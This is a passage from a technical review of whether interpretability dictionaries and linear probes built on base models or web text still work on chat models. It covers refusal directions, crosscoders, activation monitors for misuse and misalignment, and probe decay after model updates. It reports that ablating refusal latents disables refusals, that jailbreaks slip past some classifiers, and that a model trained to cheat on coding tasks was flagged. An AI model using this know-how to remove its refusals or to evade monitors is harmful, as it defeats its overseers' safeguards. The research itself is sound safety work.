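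Switching to chat text increased unexplained variance by about 5%, more than the further 2–3% added by switching to the chat model's weights. The Qwen models showed hardly any decline in any setting, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. If they are right, base models differ enough in their exposure to conversation that a transfer result for one model family is weak evidence about another.

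### Old latents in new contexts

Galichin and colleagues tested the simplest explanation for successful transfer, that chat training leaves activations nearly unchanged, by running the same SlimPajama text through each base model and its chat version. The two activations were close for most tokens, but their cosine similarity was below 0.9 for 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. The base dictionary could still reconstruct the chat activations at these tokens reasonably well.

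Their explanation is feature drift: chat training changes when existing features activate and how strongly, so the dictionary's directions remain useful although the chat model uses them on different inputs. They support it with two measures, both computed on the tokens where the models diverge. The explained ratio compares the dictionary's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two models' activations:

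$$ER = \frac{\text{mean squared error of } \hat{x}_{chat} \text{ against } x_{chat}}{\text{mean squared distance from } x_{base} \text{ to } x_{chat}}$$

The ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the dictionary's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base model's own activation was. A ratio below 1 is less demanding than it may appear, because two activations of equal length with a cosine of 0.9 are separated by a squared distance equal to 20% of their squared length. Any dictionary with an error below 20% would therefore get a ratio below 1 on these tokens. The measure confirms that the base dictionary works on diverging tokens, but it does not rule out some directions that only the chat model has.

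The intersection ratio, which is the number of latents active in both models divided by the number active in at least one, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. These dictionaries keep 100 latents per token, so the two models shared roughly 18 to 67 latents per token. Some of the difference may come from the encoder, which can replace one latent with a similar one when the activation changes slightly.

A case study of refusal gives stronger evidence. Earlier research found that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses. Researchers find this refusal direction by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Galichin and colleagues asked whether latents from a dictionary trained on the Gemma 2 2B base model could reproduce the chat model's refusal direction.

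They ranked the latents by how much more active each latent was on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. For each ranking, they then combined the directions of the top 64 latents to match the refusal direction as closely as possible. Only five latents appeared in both sets of 64. The combination from the chat model's ranking had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for the combination from the base model's.

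Both combinations were then used to intervene in the chat model:

| Latents chosen using | Safe responses to harmful requests after removing the direction | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model's activations | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model's activations | about 70% | under 5% |

Before any intervention, essentially all responses to the harmful requests were safe. Removing the combination chosen from the chat model's activations disabled refusal about as well as removing the true refusal direction.

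The web-text dictionary therefore already contained latents that could control refusal, but their roles changed between the two models, so a researcher who studied only the base model would have picked the wrong ones. However, the prompt format changed along with the weights, since the chat model received the requests in its chat template and the base model received them as plain text followed by a line break. The fit also used the known refusal direction as its target, and without it a researcher would have had to find both the latents and their proportions by other means.

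### Searching for latents that exist only in the chat model

A base dictionary cannot have a latent for a concept that the base model lacks. Crosscoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, address this by learning one dictionary for both models together. The encoder reads the two models' activations on the same text and computes a single strength $f_j$ for each latent. The decoder has two directions per latent, one for each model:

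$$\hat{h}^{base} = \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{base} + b^{base} \qquad \hat{h}^{chat} = \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{chat} + b^{chat}$$

If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model's activations, training should shrink its base direction towards zero. Researchers measure this with the relative difference between the lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{chat}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{base}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{chat}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{base}\rVert)}\right)$$

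A value of 0.5 means the two directions are equally long, and a value of 1 means the base direction has zero length. Latents above 0.9 count as chat-only. However, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that, with the original training method, many latents classified as chat-only are also present in the base model.

The problem comes from the sparsity penalty, which adds a term for each active latent proportional to the combined length of its two directions, $\lambda f_j(\lVert d_j^{base}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{chat}\rVert)$. This penalty can produce misleading results in two ways.

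Minder and colleagues call the first *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.1 to the base model's, the latent's strength is 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.3. For a true length $a$ and a learned length $d$, training minimises $(a - d)^2 + 0.3d$. The best $d$ is $a - 0.15$, or zero if that is negative. The chat direction therefore gets length 0.85 and the base direction gets length zero, so $\Delta_j$ is exactly 1 even though the base model weakly represents the concept.

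The other problem, latent decoupling, affects concepts that both models represent well. The crosscoder can represent such a concept with one shared latent or with a separate latent for each model. With equal strengths and lengths, the penalty is the same in both cases, so training does not favor the shared latent. The separate chat latent then looks as if chat training created it. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

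To detect both problems, they calculated how much of each supposedly chat-only latent's chat direction best fit the base model's activations, then divided that by the corresponding amount for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They detected shrinkage by calculating this ratio on the part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct, and decoupling by calculating it on the part that it does reconstruct.

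On Gemma 2 2B, the original method produced 3,176 chat-only latents, and most of them failed these checks. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which replaces the length penalty by keeping only the strongest latents across a batch of inputs, up to a fixed average number per input. Splitting a shared concept into two latents now takes up two of these limited places instead of one, and no penalty pushes a weak base direction all the way to zero. Most of the chat-only latents from this crosscoder passed the checks. They included latents for several triggers of refusal, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own feelings.

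Minder and colleagues also measured how much of the chat model's behaviour these latents account for. Using 512 conversations, they fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's normal ones. Adding all the latents' chat contributions closed 78% of the gap over nine tokens near the start of each reply and 59% over whole replies. Over whole replies, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder could not reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the latents did. Crosscoders therefore describe how a chat model begins its answers better than how it continues them, and an auditor studying long outputs would miss a good deal by reading only the latents.

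About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the chat template's control tokens. When Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations only at these tokens and the base model's everywhere else, predictions came about as close to the chat model's normal predictions as when they added the most chat-specific half of the latents. Much of what chat training changes is therefore concentrated at tokens that do not appear in web text. Swap tests on the Pile do not include these tokens, which may be one reason for their good results.

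Chat-only latents are compatible with feature drift. A crosscoder gives each latent one activation strength, shared by both models. If chat training makes an old direction active on harmful requests where it was previously inactive, the base model's activations on those requests do not contain it, and the crosscoder can classify it as chat-only. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that is active in new places. For an old concept, a researcher can keep the base dictionary and relabel its latents using the chat model, but a new concept requires further training of the dictionary.

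### A dictionary from pretraining text applied to GPT-4o

The "toxic persona" latent described earlier is the most prominent practical success of a dictionary fitted to pretraining text. Wang and colleagues found it by running GPT-4o on 44 prompts that tend to elicit malicious answers, before and after the fine-tuning on bad advice, and ranking the latents by how much their average activation increased. They then steered the model with each of 1,000 candidates and kept the ten that most strongly controlled malicious behaviour.

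The labels stayed fairly accurate across kinds of text. Three of the ten latents were active on sarcastic writing in pretraining documents, and in chat logs they were most active on instructions to behave as a sarcastic assistant. The toxic persona latent was most active on speech by morally dubious characters in pretraining documents, and it also responded to role-playing jailbreaks.

The latent could also reveal a problem before ordinary testing did. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples, it became clearly more active with only 5% bad data, even though the models still gave no malicious answers to the test prompts. In a separate experiment, it was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks but scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

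These experiments compare one chat model with another, so any error the dictionary makes equally in both cancels when the averages are subtracted. The method can therefore work even if the dictionary reconstructs chat activations rather poorly, as long as a few relevant latents respond differently in the two models. A monitor that judges single conversations has no second model to compare against, so the success of these experiments is weaker evidence for that use.

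Wang and colleagues call the case relatively straightforward because they already knew which behaviour to look for, had prompts that reliably produced it, and used fine-tuning brief enough to leave most representations similar. They suggest that longer training may require other tools, including crosscoders. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that elicit misbehaviour, the toxic persona latent and the three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. That is encouraging for finding unknown problems, but someone would still have had to recognise which of the 100 latents mattered.

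### Probes after a model update

A probe depends on one direction and usually one threshold, so it can fail after a change that hardly affects a dictionary's average score. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested this for the changes that developers make to deployed models. Duan trained linear probes on the original versions of two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, to detect four things in a prompt: harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse, as distinct from safe ones that only sound dangerous. After each update, Duan used the unchanged probes to score the same held-out prompts again.

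Some updates only compressed the model through quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model takes fewer computing resources to run. Others trained it further with LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and learns a small set of adjustments to them. Duan used LoRA to teach general instruction following, refusal of unsafe requests, and removal of personal information. Duan applied the safety training to an already compressed model, using a variant called QLoRA.

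| Update | Tests | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Further training often caused damage, while compression caused almost none. Merging the LoRA adjustments into the weights made no difference, so the damage comes from the training itself rather than from how the model is served.

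The table includes far fewer independent cases than tests. Duan tested every combination at six layers and with five versions of each probe, so the 720 LoRA tests come from 24 combinations of model, property and training task, and the 240 QLoRA tests from eight. The contrast between compression and training is large enough to be credible even with so few cases, and it appears in both models. The exact percentages could easily differ in other models.

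The updates affected the four kinds of probe very differently. Across all updates, including the harmless ones, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests of the personal-information probes, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. Quantization caused only 16 such drops across all probes, so at least 344 of the 420 tests of personal-information probes after further training (82%) must have shown one. These probes were also the weakest initially, with a median AUROC of 0.85 against 0.99 for refusal. The refusal probes remained mostly stable even though one of the training tasks was about refusal, so the topic of an update does not reliably predict which probes it will damage.

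The drop in AUROC understates the loss an operator would notice. Monitors of large services must run at low false positive rates, because nearly all traffic is harmless. For the harmful-request probes, median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the share of harmful requests caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. For the probes for high-stakes situations, median AUROC fell by 0.014 and the share caught fell by nearly 12 points.

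New probes trained on the updated model's activations regained most of the lost performance, so the model usually still separated the two classes, but along a somewhat different direction. Duan also tried a repair that realigns the updated model's activations with the original's and needs no labelled examples. It fixed all 111 degraded cases in a targeted set of 216. Probes therefore commonly lose accuracy after an update, but the loss is often easy to correct if somebody retests them.

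Duan's models had already been through chat training, so the benchmark does not measure how well a probe transfers from a base model to the chat model derived from it. That transfer is probably harder, partly because chat training is usually much more extensive than a small LoRA update. Duan's probes also read the last token of the formatted prompt, which typically belongs to the chat template, and Minder and colleagues found that template tokens account for much of the difference between base and chat models. *Feature Drift* provides further evidence in its refusal experiment, where latents chosen for their response to harmful requests in the base model had little control over refusal in the chat model. A good reconstruction score from a dictionary at the same layer therefore cannot replace labelled tests of a base-model probe on the chat model.

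## Same model, different text: dictionaries trained on web pages and on chats

After the swap tests on Mistral, Qwen and Gemma, the same researchers ran an experiment in 2024 that kept the model fixed and changed the training text. They trained two dictionaries on the same middle layer of the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one on the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and 25 chatbots. Both dictionaries had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. The researchers put the Pile documents into Qwen's chat template, as if a user had typed them, so both training sets included control tokens and differed mainly in the content of the text.

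### Scores on web text and on chats

The researchers scored both dictionaries on 20 samples of 2,048 tokens from each source.

| Scored on | Dictionary trained on | Explained variance | Loss recovered | Delta loss | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Chats | 81.16% | 96.18% | 0.390 | 57 |
| Chats | Pile | 75.42% | 95.07% | 0.502 | 75 |
| Pile | Chats | 74.15% | 93.66% | 0.616 | 71 |
| Pile | Pile | 80.81% | 97.11% | 0.280 | 63 |

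Each dictionary did better on the kind of text it was trained on. The Pile dictionary left about 30% more variance unexplained on chats than the chat dictionary did, and the chat dictionary left about 35% more on the Pile than the Pile dictionary did. Each dictionary also reconstructed the other kind of text less well despite activating more latents on it.

The chat dictionary transferred less well to web text than the Pile dictionary did to chats, as measured by added prediction loss. On the Pile, the chat dictionary added 2.2 times as much loss as the Pile dictionary. On chats, the Pile dictionary added 1.3 times as much loss as the chat dictionary. The Pile covers a wide range of writing, so it probably includes more of what appears in chats than chats include of what appears in the Pile.

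The Pile dictionary explains three quarters of the variance on chats and recovers 95% of the loss, so by these scores alone it looks usable there. The researchers chose refusal to test whether the dictionary also captured a specific behaviour.

### Rebuilding the refusal direction

They computed the refusal direction $r$ from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, using activations at the last token of the prompt. They then passed the same activations through each dictionary and subtracted the average reconstruction for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones:

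$$\hat{r} = \sum_j \left(\bar{f}_j^{\,harm} - \bar{f}_j^{\,safe}\right) d_j$$

Here $\bar{f}_j$ is the average strength of latent $j$ on each kind of request, and $d_j$ is its direction. The decoder's offset is the same in both averages, so it cancels. The chat dictionary's version of the direction had a clearly higher cosine similarity with the true one.

A person trying to understand refusal also wants the direction to consist of only a few latents, since nobody can make much sense of hundreds of small contributions. The researchers therefore kept only the $k$ latents with the largest differences and fitted new coefficients $c_j$ to minimise the relative error:

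$$\frac{\lVert r - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\,d_j \rVert^2}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

With a single latent, the lowest possible error is 1 minus the squared cosine between its direction and $r$, so a cosine of 0.6 leaves an error of at least 0.64. The Pile dictionary needed more than 32 latents to get a lower error than the chat dictionary did with one.

The latents were also easier to interpret in the chat dictionary. Its two most important latents were active on control tokens at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, and the third was active at the end of harmless requests. The Pile dictionary's top latent was also active on control tokens, but often at the end of the assistant's reply, and its second was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The researchers call these interpretations shallow and possibly flawed.

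Finally, they took the latent in each dictionary that was closest to the refusal direction and removed its direction from the model's activations at every layer and token. On 100 harmful requests, removing the chat dictionary's latent suppressed refusal more than removing the Pile dictionary's latent, and slightly more than removing the true refusal direction. The Pile latent was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seems to represent mentions of harm in general. This fits the earlier argument about rare concepts, since web pages often mention violence but rarely contain someone asking an assistant to help with it.

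### Chat text mattered more than chat weights

The researchers then trained two more dictionaries on the Qwen *base* model, using the same tokens and chat formatting. The base-model dictionary trained on chats reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model dictionary trained on the Pile. It also contained a latent closer to that direction than any in the Pile dictionary.

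A likely explanation is that the base model, despite having no training in refusal, already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and chat training builds refusal on that distinction. If so, a dictionary trained on many such requests can learn the relevant directions from either model. The refusal experiment in *Feature Drift* is consistent with this, since latents from a base-model dictionary could control the chat model's refusals.

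The replies in the chat data were unnecessary for this test. A dictionary trained on only the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, also rebuilt the direction better than the Pile dictionary. But the test uses activations from before the model has written anything, so replies could still matter for behaviours that develop during an answer. The replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M came from other chatbots, and the researchers suggested that replies written by Qwen itself might have worked better.

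This experiment is weak evidence for a general rule because it covers one family of very small models and one behaviour, with a single dictionary for each combination of model and text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites research showing that dictionaries trained on the same model and data learn substantially different latents when they start from different random weights. The comparison of single best latents is especially sensitive to this randomness. Several measures agreed in both the base and the chat model, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

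### A milder result on Gemma 2

A test on a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, found less of a problem. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) wanted to use the base model's Gemma Scope dictionaries to study refusals in the chat model. To check whether the dictionaries were good enough, they trained those for five middle layers further on LMSYS-Chat-1M and compared them with the originals.

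Loss recovered on the Pile was between 96% and 99% both before and after the extra training, and on the model's own replies it was already at least 98% before. The difference is clearer in the increase in loss over the unmodified model, which the table averages over the five layers.

| Text | Loss of the unmodified model | Delta loss before chat training | Delta loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, without a chat template | 2.859 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
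| The model's replies to ordinary instructions | 0.299 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Harmful requests in the chat template | 5.646 | −0.12 | 0.06 |

On the model's replies, the original dictionaries raised the loss by half and the adapted ones by a tenth. Yeo and colleagues considered this unimportant for their purpose because they looked for refusal latents in the prompt, not the reply. This fivefold reduction in added loss would be useful for monitoring replies.

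The negative value for harmful requests means the model predicted the user's text better with the reconstruction than without it, which, as noted earlier, is not evidence of faithfulness. He et al. give a related warning about Llama Scope. One of its dictionaries added 0.162 to the loss in the base model but only 0.090 in the chat model on chat logs. They attribute the smaller increase to chat tasks being less sensitive to reconstruction errors.

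The refusal direction reconstructed by the original dictionaries had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the true one, and the extra training raised this to 0.98. Yeo and colleagues call the improvement slight, but the share of the true direction's squared length missing from the best rescaled reconstruction fell from 26% to 4%.

Different measures may explain much of the gap between the cosine of 0.86, reached without any chat training, and the poor result for Qwen's Pile dictionary. Yeo and colleagues used every active latent and compared the whole reconstruction with the refusal direction, whereas the most striking result on Qwen concerns how few latents are enough to reconstruct it. A dictionary can reconstruct the direction well but need many latents to do so. The Qwen experiment grew out of an observation that a Gemma Scope dictionary for this same Gemma model spread the refusal direction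 over many latents. Likewise, the best combination of 64 web-text latents that Galichin and colleagues found for the model reached a cosine of only 0.51.

The adaptation on Gemma also changed both the weights and the text, because it started from a dictionary fitted to the base model. The results on the Pile suggest that the change in weights mattered, because training on chats reduced the added loss on web text in four of the five layers. If the dictionaries had only specialised in chats, they should have done worse on web text, as Qwen's did. Gemma Scope's dictionaries had also seen at least ten times as much text as Qwen's and had a newer design. None of these experiments separates the possible causes, but counting the latents that the adapted Gemma dictionaries need to rebuild the refusal direction would settle whether the measure is the main cause.

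Even the unadapted dictionaries contained latents that controlled refusal. Yeo and colleagues selected 20 latents for each harmful request and reversed their activations, which often made the Gemma and Llama chat models comply. However, they chose each set of latents using the same request they tested it on. They also narrowed the search with the known refusal direction, and someone looking for an unfamiliar behaviour would not have a known direction to use.

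### Detecting harmful intent

Finding latents for a known behaviour is easier than relying on them to detect misuse. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on misuse detection. They tried to detect whether a user's prompt to the Gemma 2 9B chat model had a harmful purpose, including when a jailbreak disguised that purpose or had succeeded.

Their roughly 4,000 training prompts combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety test, with ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a collection for training chat models. They added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests, and they created harmless prompts that looked dangerous by embedding alarming text in innocent tasks, such as counting the words in that text. The test prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and innocent tasks.

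A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC above 0.999 on this test set. Classifiers built on dictionary latents did worse:

- The best single latent could not even fit the training data.
- About 20 latents together could fit it and did well on held-out prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the new datasets and jailbreaks.

Smith and colleagues suspected that their dictionaries were the problem, because Gemma Scope's chat-model dictionaries had not been trained on the model's replies. They trained new dictionaries from scratch on chats and also trained existing ones further. Both approaches closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe. They saw no clear difference from starting with a different dictionary, resetting some of the latents, or adding the probe's training prompts to the chat data, but thought their tests might be too noisy to detect one.

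In another experiment, they trained a linear probe on the dictionary's full reconstruction, so the number of latents was not limited. It scored about 0.002 lower than a probe on the raw activations on familiar prompts, and 0.048 lower on new ones. The original dictionary had therefore discarded information that the probe needed when the dataset changed. Training the dictionary on chats reduced the gap on new prompts only to 0.039, or by about a fifth. Chat data may have done more to concentrate the concept in fewer latents than to restore missing information, but this reading is tentative because the results are noisy.

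Mismatched training text is therefore only part of the problem. Smith and colleagues suggested that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the dictionary may represent accidental cues as cleanly as relevant ones. They concluded that dictionaries were unlikely to transform interpretability and made basic research on them a lower priority. Team members disagreed about how much this one task should count towards that conclusion.

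The dictionaries did help find faults in the data. One latent was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected the data before training the final classifiers, and the correction probably also helped the linear probe generalise. They note that simpler methods could have found the same fault.

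Yeo and colleagues report an apparently opposite result. They trained classifiers on ordinary harmful and harmless requests and tested them on new harmful requests, some of them disguised well enough to jailbreak the model. A classifier on refusal latents got 86% right on Gemma 2 2B and 75% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 68% and 51% for linear probes on raw activations. But they counted "harmless" as the correct answer for a disguised request that the model had obeyed, so classifiers scored well by tracking the model's refusal rather than the user's intent. The linear probe on Llama scored only 3% on the disguised requests because it labelled the other 97% harmful, which is what a misuse monitor should do. The classifier on refusal latents flagged about a third of the same requests, because latents that accurately represent refusal are poor at detecting attacks that work by suppressing it.

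### Keeping conversations whole

Researchers who switch to chat data must also decide how to feed it to the model. A common method joins documents end to end and cuts the result into equal blocks, so a conversation may begin mid-block, after unrelated text that the model can still attend to. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, compared dictionaries trained on blocks of Pile text, blocks of joined conversations, and separate conversations. They used seven chat models from the Llama and Qwen families and scored the dictionaries on 5,000 held-out conversations.

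The table gives the reconstruction error for two of their standard dictionaries, as a multiple of the error after training on separate conversations.

| Model and layer | Tokens | Trained on Pile blocks | Trained on joined conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 20 | All | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 20 | Control tokens | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 18 | All | 1.5 | 1.1 |
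| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 18 | Control tokens | 23 | 1.8 |

Training on the Pile does most of its damage at control tokens, which make up a small share of a conversation, so the average over all tokens hides it. These tokens are important despite their small number, because Qwen's clearest refusal latents were active there, and Minder and colleagues found that much of what chat training changes is concentrated on them. Unlike the researchers who studied refusal in Qwen, Li and colleagues trained on the Pile as plain blocks of text, which would explain much of the gap at these tokens. Adding a chat template to web text may therefore remove some of the worst errors with little extra work, but it would not supply the harmful requests needed to learn a refusal latent.

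Training on separate conversations also produced more interpretable latents. In Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-4o found a clear pattern, with at most two exceptions, in the strongest examples of 21.1% of latents, compared with 10.2% for joined conversations and 7.0% for the Pile. Keeping conversations separate made a larger difference here than replacing web text with chats.

Li and colleagues attribute the gain to removing unrelated context, which they say adds noise to each training update. When they placed 512 tokens of unrelated text before each conversation, the updates did become noisier. Limiting separate conversations to 2,048 tokens, the length of the blocks, hardly changed the result, so longer context is not the reason. The opening control token may also contribute. Some models have extremely large activations at the first position, which this token always occupies in the test, but in joined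 text it usually appears later.

These dictionaries were each trained on 41 million tokens, about a tenth as many as in the Qwen refusal study, and longer training might narrow the differences. The error tables also omit L0, so a lower error could partly reflect more active latents. In some layers the advantage reversed, and dictionaries trained on joined conversations or even on the Pile had the lower error over all tokens.

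### The price of specialising

Narrower training data lets a dictionary of fixed size devote more latents to the data's subject. O'Neill and colleagues tested this by training dictionaries for Gemma 2 on about 195,000 medical questions and answers (50 million tokens) and comparing them with Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same size. The medical dictionaries explained roughly 15% to 20% more variance at every L0 tested, although the Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on at least 80 times as much text. The medical dictionaries had latents for specific concepts such as infectious mononucleosis.

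Part of this advantage may come from the format. O'Neill and colleagues arranged all their examples in the same way, partly so that the dictionary would need fewer latents to represent the text's structure. A doctor's chat with an assistant does not follow that structure. Muhamed and colleagues' physics dictionaries, described earlier, show that such a change can matter.

Specialising can also divide a concept too finely. In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace one that would represent the whole concept. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate in some cases where it should, because a more specific latent activates instead. For example, a latent for harmful requests might stay inactive on requests about weapons once the dictionary has a latent for those, and a monitor that used only the general latent would miss them. The Qwen chat dictionary may contain a mild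 case of splitting, because one of its two main refusal latents was often active on requests with sexual content.

O'Neill and colleagues argue that broad training data causes such problems and that narrow data reduces them. That may hold for concepts that a broad dictionary has too few latents to represent. But the domain's concepts are also more frequent in narrow data, which strengthens the training incentive to split them further, so specialising need not reduce splitting in general.

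A much wider dictionary might avoid the choice between general and specialised training. Wang and colleagues found their "toxic persona" latent in a dictionary trained on pretraining text, with 64 times as many latents as the Qwen dictionaries. But a wide dictionary can still be incomplete. O'Neill and colleagues cite an Anthropic dictionary with 34 million latents that had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model, Claude 3 Sonnet, could list them all.

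One compromise is to add relevant text to a broad training mixture. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that adding synthetic text about biological weapons gave a dictionary more latents on that subject and improved classifiers built from them. According to Smith and colleagues, Anthropic's classifiers had a slight advantage over linear probes because they could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Smith and colleagues found little benefit from using these maximum values themselves, perhaps because information about harmful intent is concentrated at the end of the user's turn in Gemma. This suggests latents are more competitive with linear probes when the evidence is scattered through a text.

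For chat models, Smith and colleagues recommend training a dictionary on pretraining text and then further on a modest amount of chat. This takes much less training than starting again and did about as well in their tests. Google DeepMind later took the same approach with Gemma Scope 2. Resetting some latents to make room for chat concepts lowered the average interpretability score, probably because the replacements had too little training. Developers need to keep scoring the adapted dictionary on other kinds of text, since a deployed assistant may read web pages and code as well as conversation. The Qwen dictionary trained only on chats more than doubled the added loss on the Pile.

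## Probes tested on datasets they were not trained on

The linear probe that Smith and colleagues trained to detect harmful intent kept an AUROC above 0.999 on new datasets and jailbreaks. Other researchers have run the same kind of test for truth, lying, answerability and uncertainty. These tests change only the data, not the model, and their results range from nearly perfect transfer to scores well below chance.

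### Frozen probes and refits

In a frozen-probe test, researchers train a probe on dataset A and score it on dataset B without changing its direction or threshold. A low score has several possible causes. The main way to tell them apart is a refit, which means training a new probe of the same kind on part of B and scoring it on the rest.

| Frozen probe on B | Refitted probe on B | Likely explanation |
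|---|---|---|
| Good AUROC, good accuracy | Good | One direction and threshold work for both datasets |
| Good AUROC, poor accuracy | Good | The direction still ranks cases correctly, but the threshold is wrong |
| Poor AUROC | Good | The activations contain usable information along a different direction |
| Poor AUROC | Poor | This kind of probe cannot read the property at that layer, or the labels are unreliable |

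A successful refit on B shows that B's two classes are separable, but not that the model represents the same concept in both datasets. In the earlier example, the accuracy of a probe with the score $c + 2k$ fell to zero when the accidental cue $k$ reversed. A refit on the new data could produce $c - 2k$, which makes no errors there but still depends mostly on the cue.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) ran both tests for answerability, meaning whether a model has the information it needs to answer a question. They used the Gemma 2 chat model and Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 131,000 latents. Their main training set was 2,000 examples from SQuAD, where each question comes with a passage that might not contain the answer. They tested on similar questions from another source (IDK), yes/no questions (BoolQ), equations that sometimes contained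 an undefined variable, and questions about the ages of famous actors and invented people.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, the best single sparse autoencoder latents were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD, and linear probes about 90%. On the other datasets, according to the abstract, the latents ranged from almost random to better than the linear probes. Both methods did well on equations at the later of the two layers tested. A few latents also did fairly well on the celebrity questions, where the linear probe did badly, but the latents did poorly on BoolQ.

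When Heindrich and colleagues searched for latents on each dataset separately, the best one always exceeded 80% accuracy. Picking the best of 131,000 latents inflates this score, but if every latent's predictions were random, the best would still get only about 60% of IDK's 484 examples right. The dictionary therefore had suitable latents for each dataset, but the search on SQuAD often failed to find them. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets.

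Rewording the SQuAD prompt in five ways hardly affected either method, so the problem came from changing the kind of question rather than the instructions around it. Linear probes trained on different random samples of SQuAD had very similar directions but quite different accuracies on the other datasets, so a transfer score from a single training sample is unreliable.

### Dictionary latents against plain probes

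In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that plain probes transferred better overall than probes trained on sparse autoencoder latents. For each of eight classification tasks, they trained one probe on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B and another on selected latents, then scored both on 300 altered examples. Three tasks changed the language, and three changed the form of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The other two used existing, harder versions of tests of grammar and logical entailment. There is a good argument for expecting the latents to transfer better, because if each one represents a single concept, a classifier limited to a few relevant latents has fewer accidental cues to learn from.

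They considered two explanations for the losses on the altered data: the latents might reflect accidental cues in the training data, or they might represent the right concept too narrowly. To test for accidental cues, they had one language model describe the top eight latents for each of three tasks and another rank the descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised AUROC on the altered data by 0.024 and 0.052 in two of the tasks. In the third, they concluded that all eight latents were needed. Accidental cues were not the main problem, since these gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift.

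The best latent for detecting the phrase "living room" was too narrow, with an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate only for English. A raw activation may still contain information about the French phrase that this latent misses.

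Restricting a classifier to few latents did help when some training labels were wrong. In a random sample of 1,000 sentences from a widely used grammar dataset, the majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on the original labels and scored them on the disputed sentences, taking the majority vote as correct. A single latent for ungrammatical text did best, followed by a probe on 128 latents and then the plain probe. A more flexible classifier can learn the annotators' mistakes along with the concept. Across all sentences, however, the three classifiers were about equally accurate.

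Using latents did not prevent reliance on a misleading cue in another dataset, of text by people and by ChatGPT. A latent that was mainly active on punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82 because the AI-written examples more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The plain probe was also most active on punctuation. Either classifier could score well on held-out examples from this dataset and fail on text with different endings.

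### True statements and lies

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) trained probes on true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger. In the 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA 2, these probes classified statements about Spanish–English translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. Transfer was weaker in the 7B version. The paper presents this difference as support for its suggestion that larger models linearly represent more general concepts, such as truth.

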